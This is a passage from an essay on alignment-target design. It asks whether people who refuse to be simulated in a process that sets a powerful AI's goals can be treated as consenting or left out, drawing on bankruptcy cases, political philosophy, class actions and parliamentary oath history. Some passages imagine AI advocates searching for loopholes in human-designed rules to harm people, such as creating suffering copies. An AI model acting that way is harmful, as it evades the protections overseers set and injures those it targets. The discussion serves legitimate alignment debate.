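When the Brazilian airline GOL filed for bankruptcy in New York, Chief Judge Glenn accepted its opt-out form in *Memorandum Opinion Confirming Debtors' Chapter 11 Plan and Overruling Objections*. Judge Denise Cote reversed him. According to the law firm Dechert, she reasoned that creditors may accept a court's power to hear the case without consenting "to any release the court may approve". A person invited into a value-setting process could similarly accept that somebody has to run it without accepting every possible result. Bloomberg Law's *Gol Bankruptcy Ruling Narrows Gap Over Liability Shield Consent* (2025) counted Cote among a growing minority, as most courts accepted opt-outs.

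Chief Judge Carl Bucki makes the fullest case against reading silence as consent in *In re The Diocese of Buffalo, N.Y.* (2026). More than 900 people had brought sexual abuse claims against the diocese, and its plan would also have released its parishes from liability. Bucki applied New York law, under which silence counts as agreement only when it misleads someone whom the silent person had a duty to answer. He found that the abuse victims had no such duty. They also had no reason to expect a plan for the diocese's debts to deal with the parishes' debts, so a release by silence would be "consent by ambush". Some claimants had died, so an unreturned form might mean only that the claimant was dead.

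The diocese had suggested that the official committee of creditors could consent on the victims' behalf unless they objected. Bucki replied that the committee had no such power. Builders who wanted an AI proxy to accept the result for someone who refused to take part would have to explain where the proxy got that power. Bucki gave more weight to a counsellor's opinion that pressing victims for explicit consent could traumatise some of them again. He ordered the committee to send the opinion to the victims' lawyers but still required victims to opt in.

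Two weeks earlier, Judge Lee Rosenthal had reached a different view in Texas, in a case about the Container Store, a retailer. Jones Day's *Southern District of Texas Clarifies Post-Purdue Course for Consensual Third-Party Releases* (2026) explains that she borrowed a rule from class actions, under which people may let a case proceed without taking part because others are protecting their interests. In bankruptcy, a creditors' committee, a government watchdog and the judge all help protect creditors' interests. Courts also ask whether the opt-out is easy, whether it is separate from the vote on the plan, whether creditors have used it, whether the payment is fair, and whether enough opt-outs would make the plan fail.

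But two classes of claimants would receive nothing from the Container Store's plan. They had no vote, because the law presumes that people in their position reject a plan. The company had sent them a form stating in bold type that failing to opt out would count as consent. Rosenthal held that the court could not infer agreement from their silence, because they had nothing to gain by agreeing, and that the company would have to ask them to opt in.

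Two further rulings bound some creditors but not others. According to the lawyers Kleinman and Gilmore, Judge Sean Lane's ruling on Azul, another Brazilian airline, bound only creditors who had returned a ballot without opting out, not those who had sent nothing back. Judge Laurel Isicoff accepted the opt-out in the Pat McGrath case, but Petrakov (2026) notes in *From Purdue to Pat McGrath* that she exempted anyone who had voted against the plan or whom the law presumed to reject it, unless they expressly agreed.

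By April 2026, GOL had appealed against Cote's decision and the government watchdog had appealed against Rosenthal's. When the diocese asked Bucki to reconsider in light of Rosenthal's ruling, he stood by his own but certified a direct appeal, because trial courts had no controlling precedent. In September, Law360's *Purdue, Ch. 15 Top Of Judges' Minds At ABI Event* reported that bankruptcy judges were still grappling with *Purdue*.

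Even the judges who accept silence as consent would give builders little help. A refuser who writes "no" on the form is like a creditor who ticks the opt-out box, and no judge in these cases treated that creditor as consenting. Refusers who do not reply may have no committee or watchdog to protect their interests, and it isn't obvious that they gain from the result. The cases also assume that opting out works, as it does for a creditor who ticks the box and can still sue the parish or the director. A refuser will live under the AI's goals even if they tick every box on the builders' form.

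### If taking part is what binds people

Judge Lane's distinction between creditors who returned a ballot and those who didn't has a parallel in political philosophy. Several writers have thought that people bind themselves by voting. If so, people who don't vote have not bound themselves in this way.

Peter Singer developed a version of this in *Democracy and Disobedience* (1973). When friends take turns buying drinks, someone who accepts a drink in every round has to pay for a round when their turn comes, even if they never agreed to the arrangement, because by joining in they led the others to rely on them. Singer argued that voters likewise lead one another to expect them to accept the result, so they must act as if they had consented to it. He called this quasi-consent, because the obligation does not depend on what the voter privately intended.

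Singer also thought that voting would be pointless if nobody ever accepted the outcome. Ramelet (2020), in *Why Voting Does Not Imply Consenting*, raises two objections. First, the argument assumes that voters are consistent, and many may not be. Second, in a bitterly divided country, people may vote only to stop a candidate whose victory they would regard as illegitimate. In the 2017 French presidential election, many people said they voted for Emmanuel Macron only to keep Marine Le Pen out, some with strong doubts about whether he was fit for the job.

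Ramelet's objections have limited force against quasi-consent. She defines consent as a person's inner acceptance of others' power over them, and Singer's obligation is supposed to arise without that acceptance. A voter who meant to reject an unwelcome result has still encouraged other people to rely on her. Quasi-consent is weaker where everyone knows that many voters will not accept defeat, because then nobody is relying on them.

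Either way, people who stay out are the least bound by this argument. The 80 participants in the value-setting process may have given one another reason to expect that they would accept the result, but the 20 refusers gave no one any such reason. (Singer had a separate argument, that a fair vote is a reasonable compromise among people who disagree. It could bind non-voters too, but not because they consented.)

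If builders count both taking part and staying away as accepting the result, nobody can withhold consent, and "consent" no longer distinguishes people who accept the AI's goals from people who don't.

### "If you don't vote, you can't complain"

Eric Crampton and Eli Dourado, two economists who choose not to vote, argued in 2011 over what voting commits a person to. People had often told Crampton that non-voters can't complain. On his blog, Offsetting Behaviour, he argued that it is voters who can't complain. He compared them to poker players, who can't complain about losing because they agreed to the rules, and said that anyone who dislikes the game should stay out of it. He thought that voters assent to the process even when it takes away other people's rights through a measure they voted against.

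Dourado, in *The ethics of not voting*, agreed that people should refuse to vote on matters that no majority has the right to decide, but denied that voting is consent, which he wrote "has to be intended". He imagined coming home to find gunmen about to kill his daughter. They offer to spare her if he rolls 100 dice and gets a one on every die. He would roll, but that would not mean he agreed that dice are a legitimate way to decide whether she lives.

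Crampton accepted the example but attributed it to duress, since nobody takes a coerced agreement seriously. He thought that in ordinary cases, how observers understand an act also matters. He tentatively suggested that people consent when they do something voluntarily and know that most others take it as consent. He added that commentators would worry less about falling turnout if voting gave the system no support.

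Refusers have a good case that they did not consent, whether Crampton or Dourado is right. If Crampton is right, people assent to the process by participating and can avoid assenting by staying out. If Dourado is right, even the participants may not have consented. However, builders could exploit a weakness in Crampton's test by announcing to the whole world that they will treat refusal as acceptance. Once everyone knew this, refusing might count as consent under the test. The duress exception would presumably apply, because anyone who wanted to avoid consenting would have to submit to the simulation, which Crampton also counts as assent.

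The saying can also mean that a person who could easily have prevented something, and didn't, has less standing to complain about it, whether or not they consented to it. That is sometimes fair, as with a club member who skipped the meeting where four people chose the date of the summer party. It is much less fair when one person's contribution would almost certainly have made no difference, as in a process with billions of participants. The argument also applies only to complaints about the outcome. A refuser may be complaining that the builders offered no acceptable way to contribute, which taking part would not have prevented.

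### What staying away reveals

The builders could treat refusal only as evidence that refusers don't mind the result, rather than as consent itself. Ramelet looked at the research on people who don't vote, and it gives mixed support at best for that inference.

A study of the 1999 Swiss parliamentary election sorted non-voters into types. About 10% had a lot of trust in politicians and institutions, and another 4% felt incompetent to judge political questions but trusted others to do it. Both groups could be described as contented. A much larger group, 33%, took no interest in politics and distrusted the current politicians but were broadly satisfied with democracy. A further 7% distrusted the politicians and were also dissatisfied with democracy. In America, non-voters tended to be twice as dissatisfied as voters with the state of democracy, according to a 1996 survey quoted by Lisa Hill.

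Some people stay away to make a point. One Dutch non-voter told an interviewer that not voting was also a form of voting, a way to say that they were through with the system. Others refuse to vote because they expect politicians to present their vote as consent. Ramelet concludes that nobody can tell what an abstainer accepts without asking.

Refusal is probably even harder to interpret as contentment, since some likely reasons for it, such as distrust of the builders or opposition to the whole project, are also reasons to reject the result. Builders who want to know could add a separate question to the form that offers simulation, asking whether the person will accept the AI's goals and allowing them to answer "no".

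### When a refusal might not count

The philosopher David Estlund offers builders a way around these problems in *Democratic Authority* (2008). Most people agree that some consent is void, such as a signature given at gunpoint. Estlund asks why refusals should always be valid when agreements are not.

Estlund imagines a plane crash after which a flight attendant orders a passenger to help with the injured. The passenger refuses to accept her authority. Ordinary consent theory implies that she has none over him. Estlund thinks the refusal is void because it was wrong, so the passenger has to follow her instructions as if he had agreed to. Estlund calls this *normative consent*. He applies it to democracy by arguing that people would be wrong to refuse the authority of a system that tends to decide well and that everyone with a reasonable outlook could accept.

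Builders who used this argument would have to show that refusing was wrong, but they would no longer need to treat silence as consent. A person might refuse to be modelled, reject the AI's authority, or both. Refusing to be modelled is not obviously wrong if the person is protecting their privacy or fears that the model will suffer. Rejecting the AI's authority might be wrong if the value-setting process were good enough and the alternatives were terrible. But most refusers have only refused to be modelled, and that refusal cannot be voided on the grounds that rejecting the AI's authority would be wrong.

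The usual objection to normative consent is that consent isn't needed to explain the duty to obey. The passenger already had a duty to help injured people, and the flight attendant knew how. That may be enough to explain why he should do as she says, without imagining an agreement he never made. Estlund could reply that the duty to help does not by itself explain why the passenger must take orders from *her*, when he could help in his own way.

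Another objection, which matters more for an AI, is that a refusal is often binding even when it is wrong. If a man meanly refuses to lend his neighbour a ladder, the neighbour still may not take it. Estlund's argument concerns authority, which he defines as the power to give people duties by commanding them, and he treats permission to use force as a separate issue. A very powerful AI might rarely command people. It would mostly act on them and on the world around them, and for that it needs a permission that normative consent may not supply. For the same reason, a person who wrongly refused to be simulated would not have given the builders permission to simulate them.

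### Being bound and being owed a say

Even if one of these arguments worked, it would show only that the result binds refusers. It would not establish the builders' claim that they may leave refusers out of the decision.

People are often bound by rules they have no right to a say in. A tourist has to obey the local speed limit but cannot vote for the council that set it. But people who consent to be bound often have a say because they consented. Locke thought that anyone who agrees to form a political society agrees to accept the decisions of a majority of its members, and is one of those members. Someone who joins a tennis club agrees to follow whatever the annual meeting decides, and gets a vote there.

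Bankruptcy law separates the two issues. A chapter 11 plan cancels the company's debts whether or not each creditor agrees. Creditors who stand to lose part of what they are owed can usually vote on the plan, and those who don't vote keep their share of the payment. The two classes in the Container Store case lost their claims against the company without a vote. The debts could be canceled without the consent of either the creditors who could vote or those who couldn't, so consent can't explain why only some had a vote.

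Suppose one of the 20 refusers writes to the builders, "I won't be simulated, but I will live with whatever you decide. Here is what I think you should do." This person has accepted the result in advance, more clearly than anyone who stayed silent, and has also asked for a say in it. Their acceptance gives the builders no reason to ignore their advice. Another refuser might write that the result will have no authority over them. That doesn't prove the builders owe them a say, since a stranger whom the AI would never affect could write the same thing. They would need some other ground, such as the fact that the AI's goals will govern their life, which is true whether or not they consent.

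## Can refusal be treated as leaving when nobody can leave?

A refuser who writes that the result will have no authority over her sounds like someone resigning from a club. When a member resigns, the others stop sending her the agenda, and nobody thinks this wrongs her, because the club's decisions no longer affect her. Builders could say the same about the 20 refusers, except that the refusers, like Hume's passenger, cannot leave.

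### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert O. Hirschman (1970) distinguished two ways people respond when a firm, an organisation or a country lets them down. They can leave without trying to fix anything, which he called *exit*, or speak up and try to put things right, which he called *voice*. A customer who dislikes a bakery's bread can buy bread elsewhere or complain to the baker.

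Hirschman thought Americans were unusually fond of exit, having left Europe and then moved west. He called these "true exits", because the people who left weren't trying to improve the places they came from and soon stopped caring what happened there. It is harder to leave a public good, which reaches everyone in a community whether or not they want it. A parent can take a child out of a bad state school but will still live among people who went to it. Similarly, people who refuse to contribute to an AI's goals would still have to live with them.

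An organisation also learns very little from exit. In a follow-up article, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1974), Hirschman contrasted the detail in people's complaints with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". He was thinking of services such as day care, where neither parents nor providers know quite what good provision looks like, so the providers need to hear what went wrong. Builders trying to find out what humanity wants are at least as ignorant, and they can't learn it from an unreturned form.

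In *Voting with Your Feet*, the political theorist Mark Warren (2011) complained that democratic theorists had left the study of exit to economists. He argued that being able to leave is an effective form of power that takes little effort to use, particularly for people without a voice, because it makes those in charge more responsive. A school voucher, for example, lets poorer parents leave a bad school as richer ones already can. Warren wanted exit to be as central to the design of democracy as voting, with people holding both powers. Builders who treat refusal as exit would instead be using the idea to take influence from people who have not gained any power by leaving.

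Exit gives people power only if someone minds losing them. The Wallenberg family once controlled 40% of the Swedish stock market, and Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the family could have moved its money abroad. A single refuser has no such leverage. The builders lose only one model out of many, and hardly even that if Yudkowsky was right that crude guesses about people might be enough. They would probably take notice only if a large part of the population refused.

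One kind of exit remains open to refusers. Montanaro's *Discursive Exit* discusses women who stayed away from the Women's March because they rejected its claims of unity and solidarity. They refused to be represented by it. A refuser can similarly deny the builders the right to say that the AI is doing what she wants. This limits what the builders can honestly claim, but doesn't change what the AI does to her.

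### A principle to test

The example of the club suggests that builders may leave a person out of a decision if the decision does not affect that person. This seems fair because the person gives up their influence over the decision and escapes its effects.

The principle only describes one situation in which leaving people out would be acceptable. It doesn't imply that everyone a decision affects must have a say in it, so the tourist who has to obey the local speed limit is no counterexample. If an AI could leave refusers alone, that would be enough for the builders, who wouldn't need to argue that silence is consent or that refusal forfeits a say.

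### Who may leave a class action

American courts apply something close to this principle in class actions, where a few people sue on behalf of many others with similar claims. A judgment can bind everyone in the class, including people who took no part in the case.

In *Phillips Petroleum Company v. Shutts* (1985), owners of gas rights brought a class action for interest on royalties the company had paid late. Most lived outside Kansas, where the case was heard, and the company argued that the Kansas court had no power over them. The Supreme Court held that the Kansas court could bind absent members if they received notice, could appear in person or through a lawyer, were adequately represented, and could opt out by returning a form within a reasonable time. It did not require them to opt in. *Do Mandatory Monetary Settlement Classes Violate Due Process?* explains that the justices reasoned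 that members who stayed in had effectively consented to the court's jurisdiction.

About 3,400 owners opted out. They gave up any share of the award, and the judgment didn't bind them, so they could still sue the company themselves. The court also excluded 1,500 people whose notices the post office couldn't deliver, which left 28,100 in the class.

Opting out on this scale is rare. Cottreau (1998) cites a study of federal class actions in which the median share of members who opted out was 0.1% or 0.2%, and suggests that people may stay in because they know too little about the case or have too little money at stake. Those who leave do no harm to those who stay, because money can be divided. The company can pay 28,100 people without paying the other 3,400.

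Some remedies can't be divided. If prisoners sue over a dangerous ventilation system, the court can't order the prison to clean the air for some inmates and not for others. Federal rules therefore allow mandatory classes, which members have no right to leave. The Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), when it ruled that employees' individual claims for back pay did not belong in a mandatory class. *Shutts* guaranteed a right to opt out only in cases wholly or mainly about money. A lower court later extended that right to mandatory classes whose members also had money claims. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision in *Ticor Title Ins. Co. v. Brown* (1994) but dismissed the case without deciding the point, and the dissenting justices objected to the uncertainty this would leave.

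People who can't leave a class are still entitled to be properly represented. The leading case is *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940), which began when a Black family bought a house in Chicago. White landowners had agreed not to let Black people live in the area, but the agreement took effect only if the owners of 95% of the street frontage signed it. The parties to an earlier lawsuit had told the court that this had happened, though the actual figure was about 54%. The Illinois courts held that the earlier case had been a class action on behalf of all the landowners and had settled the matter, even for the Hansberrys, who had taken no part in it. The Supreme Court disagreed, because some landowners wanted to enforce the agreement and others wanted to resist it, and neither group could represent the other.

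Under the traditional view, class members who were inadequately represented can attack the judgment in a later case. In *Collateral Attack and the Role of Adequate Representation in Class Suits*, Woolley (2010) traces this view to *Hansberry*.

If an AI's goals are like the royalties, refusers can leave, and the builders owe them no part in the decision. If the goals are like the prison's ventilation, refusers can't leave, and the builders would have to make sure that somebody represents them. The 80 participants may be the wrong people to do this, because a participant who thinks simulations are harmless can't speak for a refuser who thinks the simulations suffer, just as the landowners who wanted the agreement couldn't speak for the Hansberrys. Refusers also couldn't count on challenging the result after the AI has started to act on it.

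Refusers also haven't asked for the same thing as the 3,400 royalty owners, who requested exclusion from the lawsuit. A refuser may reject only the modelling and want everything else the participants get, including a cure for her illness if the AI finds one, so the builders couldn't assume she would leave if they could let her.

### The Amish and Social Security

People can sometimes leave one part of an arrangement and stay in the rest. The Amish, a Christian group living mostly in American farming communities, believe they should look after their own old and sick, and many object to public insurance. In 1961 tax officers seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania who had refused to pay Social Security tax. In 1965 Congress created an exemption for self-employed members of religious groups that reject insurance and have long provided for their dependent members.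 Those who claim it pay no Social Security tax and give up the benefits.

The exemption works because the scheme consists largely of payments in and payments out. If a farmer stops contributing and will never draw a pension, the other members are in roughly the same position as before. When an Amish employer asked not to pay the tax for his workers, the Supreme Court refused in *United States v. Lee* (1982), partly because he would have been imposing his faith on them. (Congress later extended the exemption to Amish employees of Amish employers.)

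The political theorist Jeff Spinner described the Amish as partial citizens in *The Boundaries of Citizenship* (1994). He thought a liberal state could excuse them from some of what it expects of other citizens because they keep to themselves, take little part in public life and ask for few of its benefits. Builders might like to see refusers as partial citizens of the AI's world, excused from the modelling and the decision.

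An Amish farmer who claims the religious exemption from Social Security can still vote for the members of Congress who write the Social Security Act, though many Amish people choose not to vote. Congress exempted him from the tax and withheld the pension, but it let him keep his vote because he still lives under every other law it passes. He can also change his mind. If he leaves the church, the exemption ends and he pays the tax.

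On this model, a refuser could give up her say on matters where the AI actually leaves her unaffected, and keep it on the rest. She would have a say on fewer matters if the builders could switch off more of the AI's influence for her alone.

### From a collective procedure to an individual one

Yudkowsky considered replacing CEV's single combined result with an AI that grants each person their own wish. This might seem to leave refusers alone automatically. He thought it could be a good arrangement for humanity to end up with, but a bad one to start with.

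Any individual procedure needs rules about who counts as an individual and what happens when one person's wishes affect somebody else. Nobody could later revise those rules for everyone, as people's combined wishes can in a collective procedure, so any mistake the programmers made would last forever. Yudkowsky called this "a one-way hatch" because people can move from a collective procedure to an individual one but can't come back.

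He used infants as an example. A six-month-old may have no wish to become an adult human, since that is the parents' plan. An AI that served only the infant's own wishes might develop the infant into something else. Most parents would not call that leaving the infant alone, even though the AI had ignored everyone else's wishes.

Yudkowsky asked Christian Rovner, a reader who worried about coercion, whether he wanted a small minority's belief in an inalienable right to have power over him if he didn't share it. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky replied that this was already an individual procedure, and that building it in would mean choosing libertarianism on humanity's behalf. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to propose a starting point that allows coercion. He defended that starting point on grounds of caution, and would have started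 with individuals if it were possible to switch only from an individual procedure to a collective one.

The argument is a fair reason for caution about humanity's future as a whole, but it offers refusers little. They get a way out only if the collective result creates one, and Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He called this "a real possibility" and thought that trying to rule it out in advance would be dangerous. The outvoted 20% in his example did at least take part. If the builders exclude refusers, the people most likely to want a way out have no say in whether to create one. Suppose 35 of the 80 participants and all 20 refusers would like to move to an individual procedure. They make up a majority, 55 of 100 people, but the builders will count only 35 of 80.

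Yudkowsky's caution doesn't rule out a temporary exemption either. The AI could keep away from refusers, as far as that is possible, until the collective result overrides the exemption, and this could be reversed. He might object that the programmers would still be writing their own moral views into the starting point. But a rule that drops refusers would also be the programmers' choice.

### Preferences about other people

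Thomas Cederborg, who analyses proposed goals for very powerful AIs, reaches a demand similar to Rovner's by a different argument. In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, he considers Steve, an ordinary person with no special influence over an AI that takes its goals from billions of people. Rules about what the AI may do to Steve won't protect him much, because a sufficiently clever AI that aims to harm him will find a way round them. His safety depends mainly on the AI's goals concerning him. Cederborg therefore thinks each person should have meaningful influence over which preferences *about them* the AI adopts.

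He uses a deliberately trivial case to show that no AI can offer this if it simply does what a group wants. Dave likes cracking his knuckles and wants to keep liking it. Everyone else would prefer that he stop liking it. They feel about as strongly as he does, they agree about everything else, and none of them has any view about personal autonomy. The AI could change Dave's taste without side effects, and it would have to do so if it did what the group wants.

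CEV would leave Dave alone only if enough of the others turned out to care about leaving people alone. In real life they might, but Cederborg's example assumes that too few do. Even if enough of them did, Dave's safety would depend on other people's opinions, which is what Rovner objected to.

In ordinary politics, minorities have some protection because they can resist or leave. Cederborg imagines a majority of 51% who agree about everything and think it would be mildly nice if the other 49% suffered. In a normal country they wouldn't act on this preference because doing so might start a civil war, but they wouldn't have to worry about that if a powerful AI carried out their wishes.

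Cederborg has also suggested a rule for amending one version of CEV. The AI would take account of a preference about Steve only if the preference expresses concern for Steve's well-being, or if Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The rule would sort other people's wishes roughly like this:

| Somebody's preference | Does it count? |
| --- | --- |
| That Steve recovers from his illness | Yes, because it expresses concern for him |
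| That Steve suffers for his heresy | No, unless he would approve |
| That Steve joins their band | Only if he would approve |
| That Steve suffers now so that his soul will be saved | Unclear |
| That the AI dams the river above Steve's house, for the electricity | The rule doesn't apply, because the preference isn't about Steve |

The rule has an advantage over promising people control of outcomes. If two people both want the last plot on the same beach, an AI can't give each of them control over it, but it can ignore spiteful preferences about either of them without contradicting itself. Cederborg points out that giving everyone this kind of influence over what the AI adopts is a coherent proposal, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone gets what they want.

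The case of Steve's soul is harder. The person who wants him to suffer may be sincerely concerned for him, and whether that counts depends on whose idea of well-being the AI uses. The same problem could affect refusers. A well-meaning participant might want the AI to model them because they would be better off if it understood them properly. If the AI accepts this as concern, the rule allows the modeling that the refusers declined. Builders could prevent this by having the AI judge Steve's well-being by his own standards, but then it has to know what those are.

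The dam shows a different limit of Cederborg's rule, which protects people from being targeted but not from side effects. Being targeted may be the worst danger, but Steve's house floods even though nobody who wants the dam has anything against him. Cederborg describes this kind of influence as necessary but far from sufficient for a safe design.

Builders could try a stricter rule that forbids the AI to do anything that makes a refuser worse off. Cederborg considers a similar restriction for everyone and argues that, in a large group, every possible action makes somebody worse off, including doing nothing. For example, one refuser may need a medicine that only the AI could discover, while another regards the AI's existence as a desecration. There might be some action that harms none of 20 refusers, but there almost certainly isn't one that harms none of millions.

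### How would the AI know what a refuser approves of?

Cederborg's rule refers to what Steve *would* approve of. For most people, the AI could predict this from the model it has already built of them, but it has no model of a refuser. To predict whether she would approve of a preference about her, it would have to work out how she thinks, which she asked the builders not to do. Applying the rule to her more accurately would therefore override her refusal more completely.

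The obvious alternative is to ask her. The rule would then depend on what she does approve of, not on what she would approve of, and many refusers would probably prefer that. Asking would work for the invitation to join the band, but the AI may be weighing millions of wishes that mention her, which is far more than anyone would want to be asked about. Some of those wishes may also concern situations that no present-day person could understand.

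The AI could also treat anything she has not answered as unapproved. It would then act only on other people's concern for her and on anything she had expressly accepted. She would lose a few harmless things, such as the AI's help for a friend who wants her in the band, though the friend could still phone her. The AI would not have to predict what she thinks, but it would need a general standard of well-being, such as health, safety and freedom from pain, to decide what counts as concern. The builders would also have to specify that modelling someone against her will never counts as concern.

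The AI would also have to know that she exists, because to discard a preference about her, it has to recognise that the preference refers to her, even if it only mentions "heretics" or "everyone who refused". That requires some sort of record of her, which many refusers might tolerate, since tax offices already keep one.

Cederborg's rule could be adapted for refusers in this way. It would give them something like a veto over hostile interference that they could use without a simulation. It would not amount to leaving them alone, because of the dam.

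### A separate world for everyone

If side effects are the problem, builders could try to put people where the side effects can't reach them. In *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, Roko (2024), a writer on the forum LessWrong, suggested giving every person a utopia of their own. An AI advocate for each person would work out their extrapolated wishes and arrange their share of the world to suit them. People who liked each other could pool their resources. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, such as bans on unwanted torture and on using one's utopia as a weapon. Roko argued that people would have much less to fight about because they would control places that don't overlap.

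The principle that declining to take part forfeits a say looks strongest when the refuser has a valley of her own. If she lives there without an advocate and makes her own arrangements, she has no obvious claim to a say in how her neighbour decorates his valley.

In the discussion under Roko's proposal, Cederborg assumed the AIs would enforce all the rules perfectly and every advocate would represent its person faithfully. He then described Bob, who doesn't want to hurt anyone but believes an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's advocate sets out to punish him. The rules forbid it to torture anyone, and they let it create new minds only if those minds enthusiastically consent to existing. So it designs OldSteve, a person Steve might have become in other circumstances and whom Steve regards as a version of himself. OldSteve thinks he had a moral duty to be created,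 and he consents. He then suffers terribly because of how his mind works, without anybody doing anything to him. Bob's advocate can make many copies of him and keep them alive for a long time, which would horrify Steve but break no rule.

The designers could forbid this particular trick, but Cederborg compares the result to keeping a clever AI in a box that humans designed, because the advocate would look for gaps that no human had thought of. Cederborg would rather avoid building advocates with hostile aims, which is the purpose of his rule about preferences.

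Someone who refused because she feared creating a conscious copy of herself may be worse off than Steve. If her neighbours can make such copies in their own utopias, staying in her valley doesn't protect her from what she feared.

One of Roko's answers was that people who live far apart rarely harm each other, so policing should be easier than it is now. Another was a "cosmic block", which would stop other utopias from knowing that a person exists, apart from a few specified checks. Cederborg replied that the block would require people to forget much of their lives. If Bob is to know nothing of Steve, he must also forget every conversation he ever had about Steve, and two old friends might no longer understand why they once nearly stopped speaking. Bob's advocate would still be looking for heretics in general, and might find Steve through his effects on other people.

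Roko also proposed that anyone could stop a computation in another utopia by giving up as many resources as it uses. The system would then destroy both amounts. This is meant to make interference a large sacrifice, but Cederborg pointed out that it is a small one for people who don't need much. Suppose 19 people have one unit of resources each, and ten of them dislike the other nine. The ten give up nine of their ten units, which wipes out everything the nine have. Each of the ten is left with a tenth of a unit. If that is enough for the life they want, they have killed nine people while losing almost nothing that matters to them.

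Refusers fare worse when there are few of them. If each of the 100 people has one unit, the 80 participants could destroy everything the 20 refusers have by giving up 20 units, and would keep three quarters of their own. Roko thought that the system should forbid threats, and that a majority determined to crush everyone else would prevent such a system from being built. Cederborg answered that a ban on threats wouldn't help, because his majority would carry out the attack without bargaining for anything.

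These exchanges concern unusually malicious people and advocates, and Roko may be right that most people care more about their own surroundings than about anyone else's. For many everyday matters, separate domains could leave refusers alone well enough for the principle to apply. The builders could then fairly exclude refusers from decisions about how the participants' cities look or what their festivals celebrate.

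Somebody still has to decide how large each share is, what counts as torture, which minds people may create, and what happens to a child born in one domain who wants to live in another. These decisions would bind the refuser in her valley as much as anyone. Roko suggested that an AI-assisted negotiation could settle the baseline rules when the system is set up. If the advocates conduct that negotiation, nobody will represent the refuser.

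## When does a condition on taking part disenfranchise those who refuse it?

Some Amish people refuse a say in American elections because they believe that people who help elect a government share responsibility for the force it uses. Others want to vote, but many states ask voters for photo identification, and they won't pose for a photograph because they think the Bible's ban on graven images forbids it. Szulewski (2017), in *Forgotten Voters*, describes both groups. People also change their minds about voting. When Republican campaigners courted the Amish in 2004, the number registered in one Pennsylvania county rose by 169%.

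If people are asked only whether they agree to be simulated, the builders can't tell whether someone who says no wants no part in setting the AI's goals or would willingly give their views on those goals in writing.

In 2012, a federal court rejected Texas's argument that anyone who did not comply with its strict photo identification law had "chosen" not to vote. (The Supreme Court set the ruling aside in 2013, after striking down the formula that had required Texas to seek approval for the law.) By Texas's reasoning, no condition that people are physically able to meet could disenfranchise them. A state could require every voter to eat pork at the polling station, and observant Jews and Muslims who refused would count as having chosen not to vote.

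Some conditions are harmless. Voters have to register and mark the paper legibly, and someone who insists on voting aloud instead has no grounds for complaint. Parliaments and courts have been arguing for more than three centuries about which conditions are harmless, mostly in cases about oaths.

### A promise without an oath

Quakers refuse to swear oaths, which they regard as sacrilegious. In 1698 the voters of Chipping Wycombe elected a Quaker, John Archdale, to the House of Commons. He told the Speaker that his religion forbade him to take the required oaths, that he meant no disloyalty to the king, and that he hoped the House would accept his solemn declaration instead. The House ordered a by-election to replace him.

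Another Quaker, Joseph Pease, fared better in 1833 (Rix 2026, *Quakers in the Commons*). He too asked to affirm, that is, to make a solemn promise without swearing. A committee looked into the law, and within a week the House agreed, to loud cheers.

The law on this point had hardly changed. An Act of 1695 already let Quakers affirm instead of swearing, except when they gave evidence, sat on a jury or took paid office under the Crown. The exceptions did not mention Parliament. According to *The Parliamentary Oath* (Wood and Walker, 2000), the committee concluded that the Quakers' right to affirm covered the parliamentary oath. On that reading, Archdale had probably been entitled to his seat as well.

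Parliament wanted a promise of loyalty, which an affirmation provides. Swearing only made the promise more solemn for people who believed in swearing, so the House lost nothing by letting Pease affirm instead. Builders could similarly ask what they need from a simulation, and whether someone who refuses it could provide that in another form.

Conditions can also shut out people whom nobody meant to exclude. After the Gunpowder Plot, a Catholic plot to blow up Parliament, James I introduced an oath against Catholics that ended with the words "upon the true faith of a Christian". The drafters almost certainly did not have Jews in mind, since the law then barred them from England. But in 1850 a similar phrase kept Lionel de Rothschild out of the seat that the City of London had elected him to three years earlier. The House let him swear on the Old Testament with his head covered, then turned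 him away because he left out the phrase. Jewish members could not take their seats until 1858. Similarly, builders who accept only simulations will exclude people who think that simulations can suffer, even if they have nothing against them.

### An exemption that did not fit

Parliament dealt with the excluded groups one at a time. According to the Hansard Society's *MPs and the parliamentary oath of allegiance*, most of them got a workaround during the nineteenth century, but atheists did not.

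In May 1880 Bradlaugh, a well-known atheist whom Northampton had just elected, asked to affirm instead of taking the oath. By then Quakers could do so, as could anyone else with a right to affirm in court. The BBC's *The difference between 'affirmation' and 'oath'* explains that this didn't help atheists, who were not supposed to affirm in court because witnesses did it "in the Presence of Almighty God". Bradlaugh was willing to meet either condition, but when he offered to take the ordinary oath, the House refused that too because he didn't believe in God.

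In July the House let members who claimed a legal right to affirm do so, according to UK Parliament's record. Any who voted without a valid oath or affirmation faced a penalty of £500 for each vote and the loss of their seat. Bradlaugh affirmed, and the courts decided that he had no such right. The House threw him out four times, and Northampton re-elected him each time. He often sat behind the bar that marks the edge of the chamber, and he addressed the House from there several times, but he couldn't vote. The standoff lasted six years, according to Humanists UK's *Unholy Histories*. In 1886 the Speaker refused to let anyone object to Bradlaugh taking the oath, and Bradlaugh took his seat. An Act of 1888 gave everyone the right to affirm, and members who affirm today don't have to say why.

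Exemptions for specific groups miss any group that nobody thought to name. Builders who excused people from simulation only on religious grounds would leave out an atheist who refuses because her copy might be conscious.

### Two oaths in Strasbourg

San Marino used to make new members of its parliament swear loyalty on the Gospels. In 1993 Cristoforo Buscarini and two colleagues signed the oath without the reference to the Gospels. The parliament ordered them to take it again in full or lose their seats, so they complied under protest and filed a complaint. In *Buscarini and Others v. San Marino* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found that San Marino had violated their freedom of conscience.

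The government argued that the phrase had become traditional and helped hold society together. The judges thought it still made members swear allegiance to a religion. They also found it contradictory to require members of a parliament, which is supposed to represent different views, to commit first to a particular set of beliefs. San Marino had also shown that it could manage without the Gospels, because later in 1993 it let new members swear "on my honour" instead.

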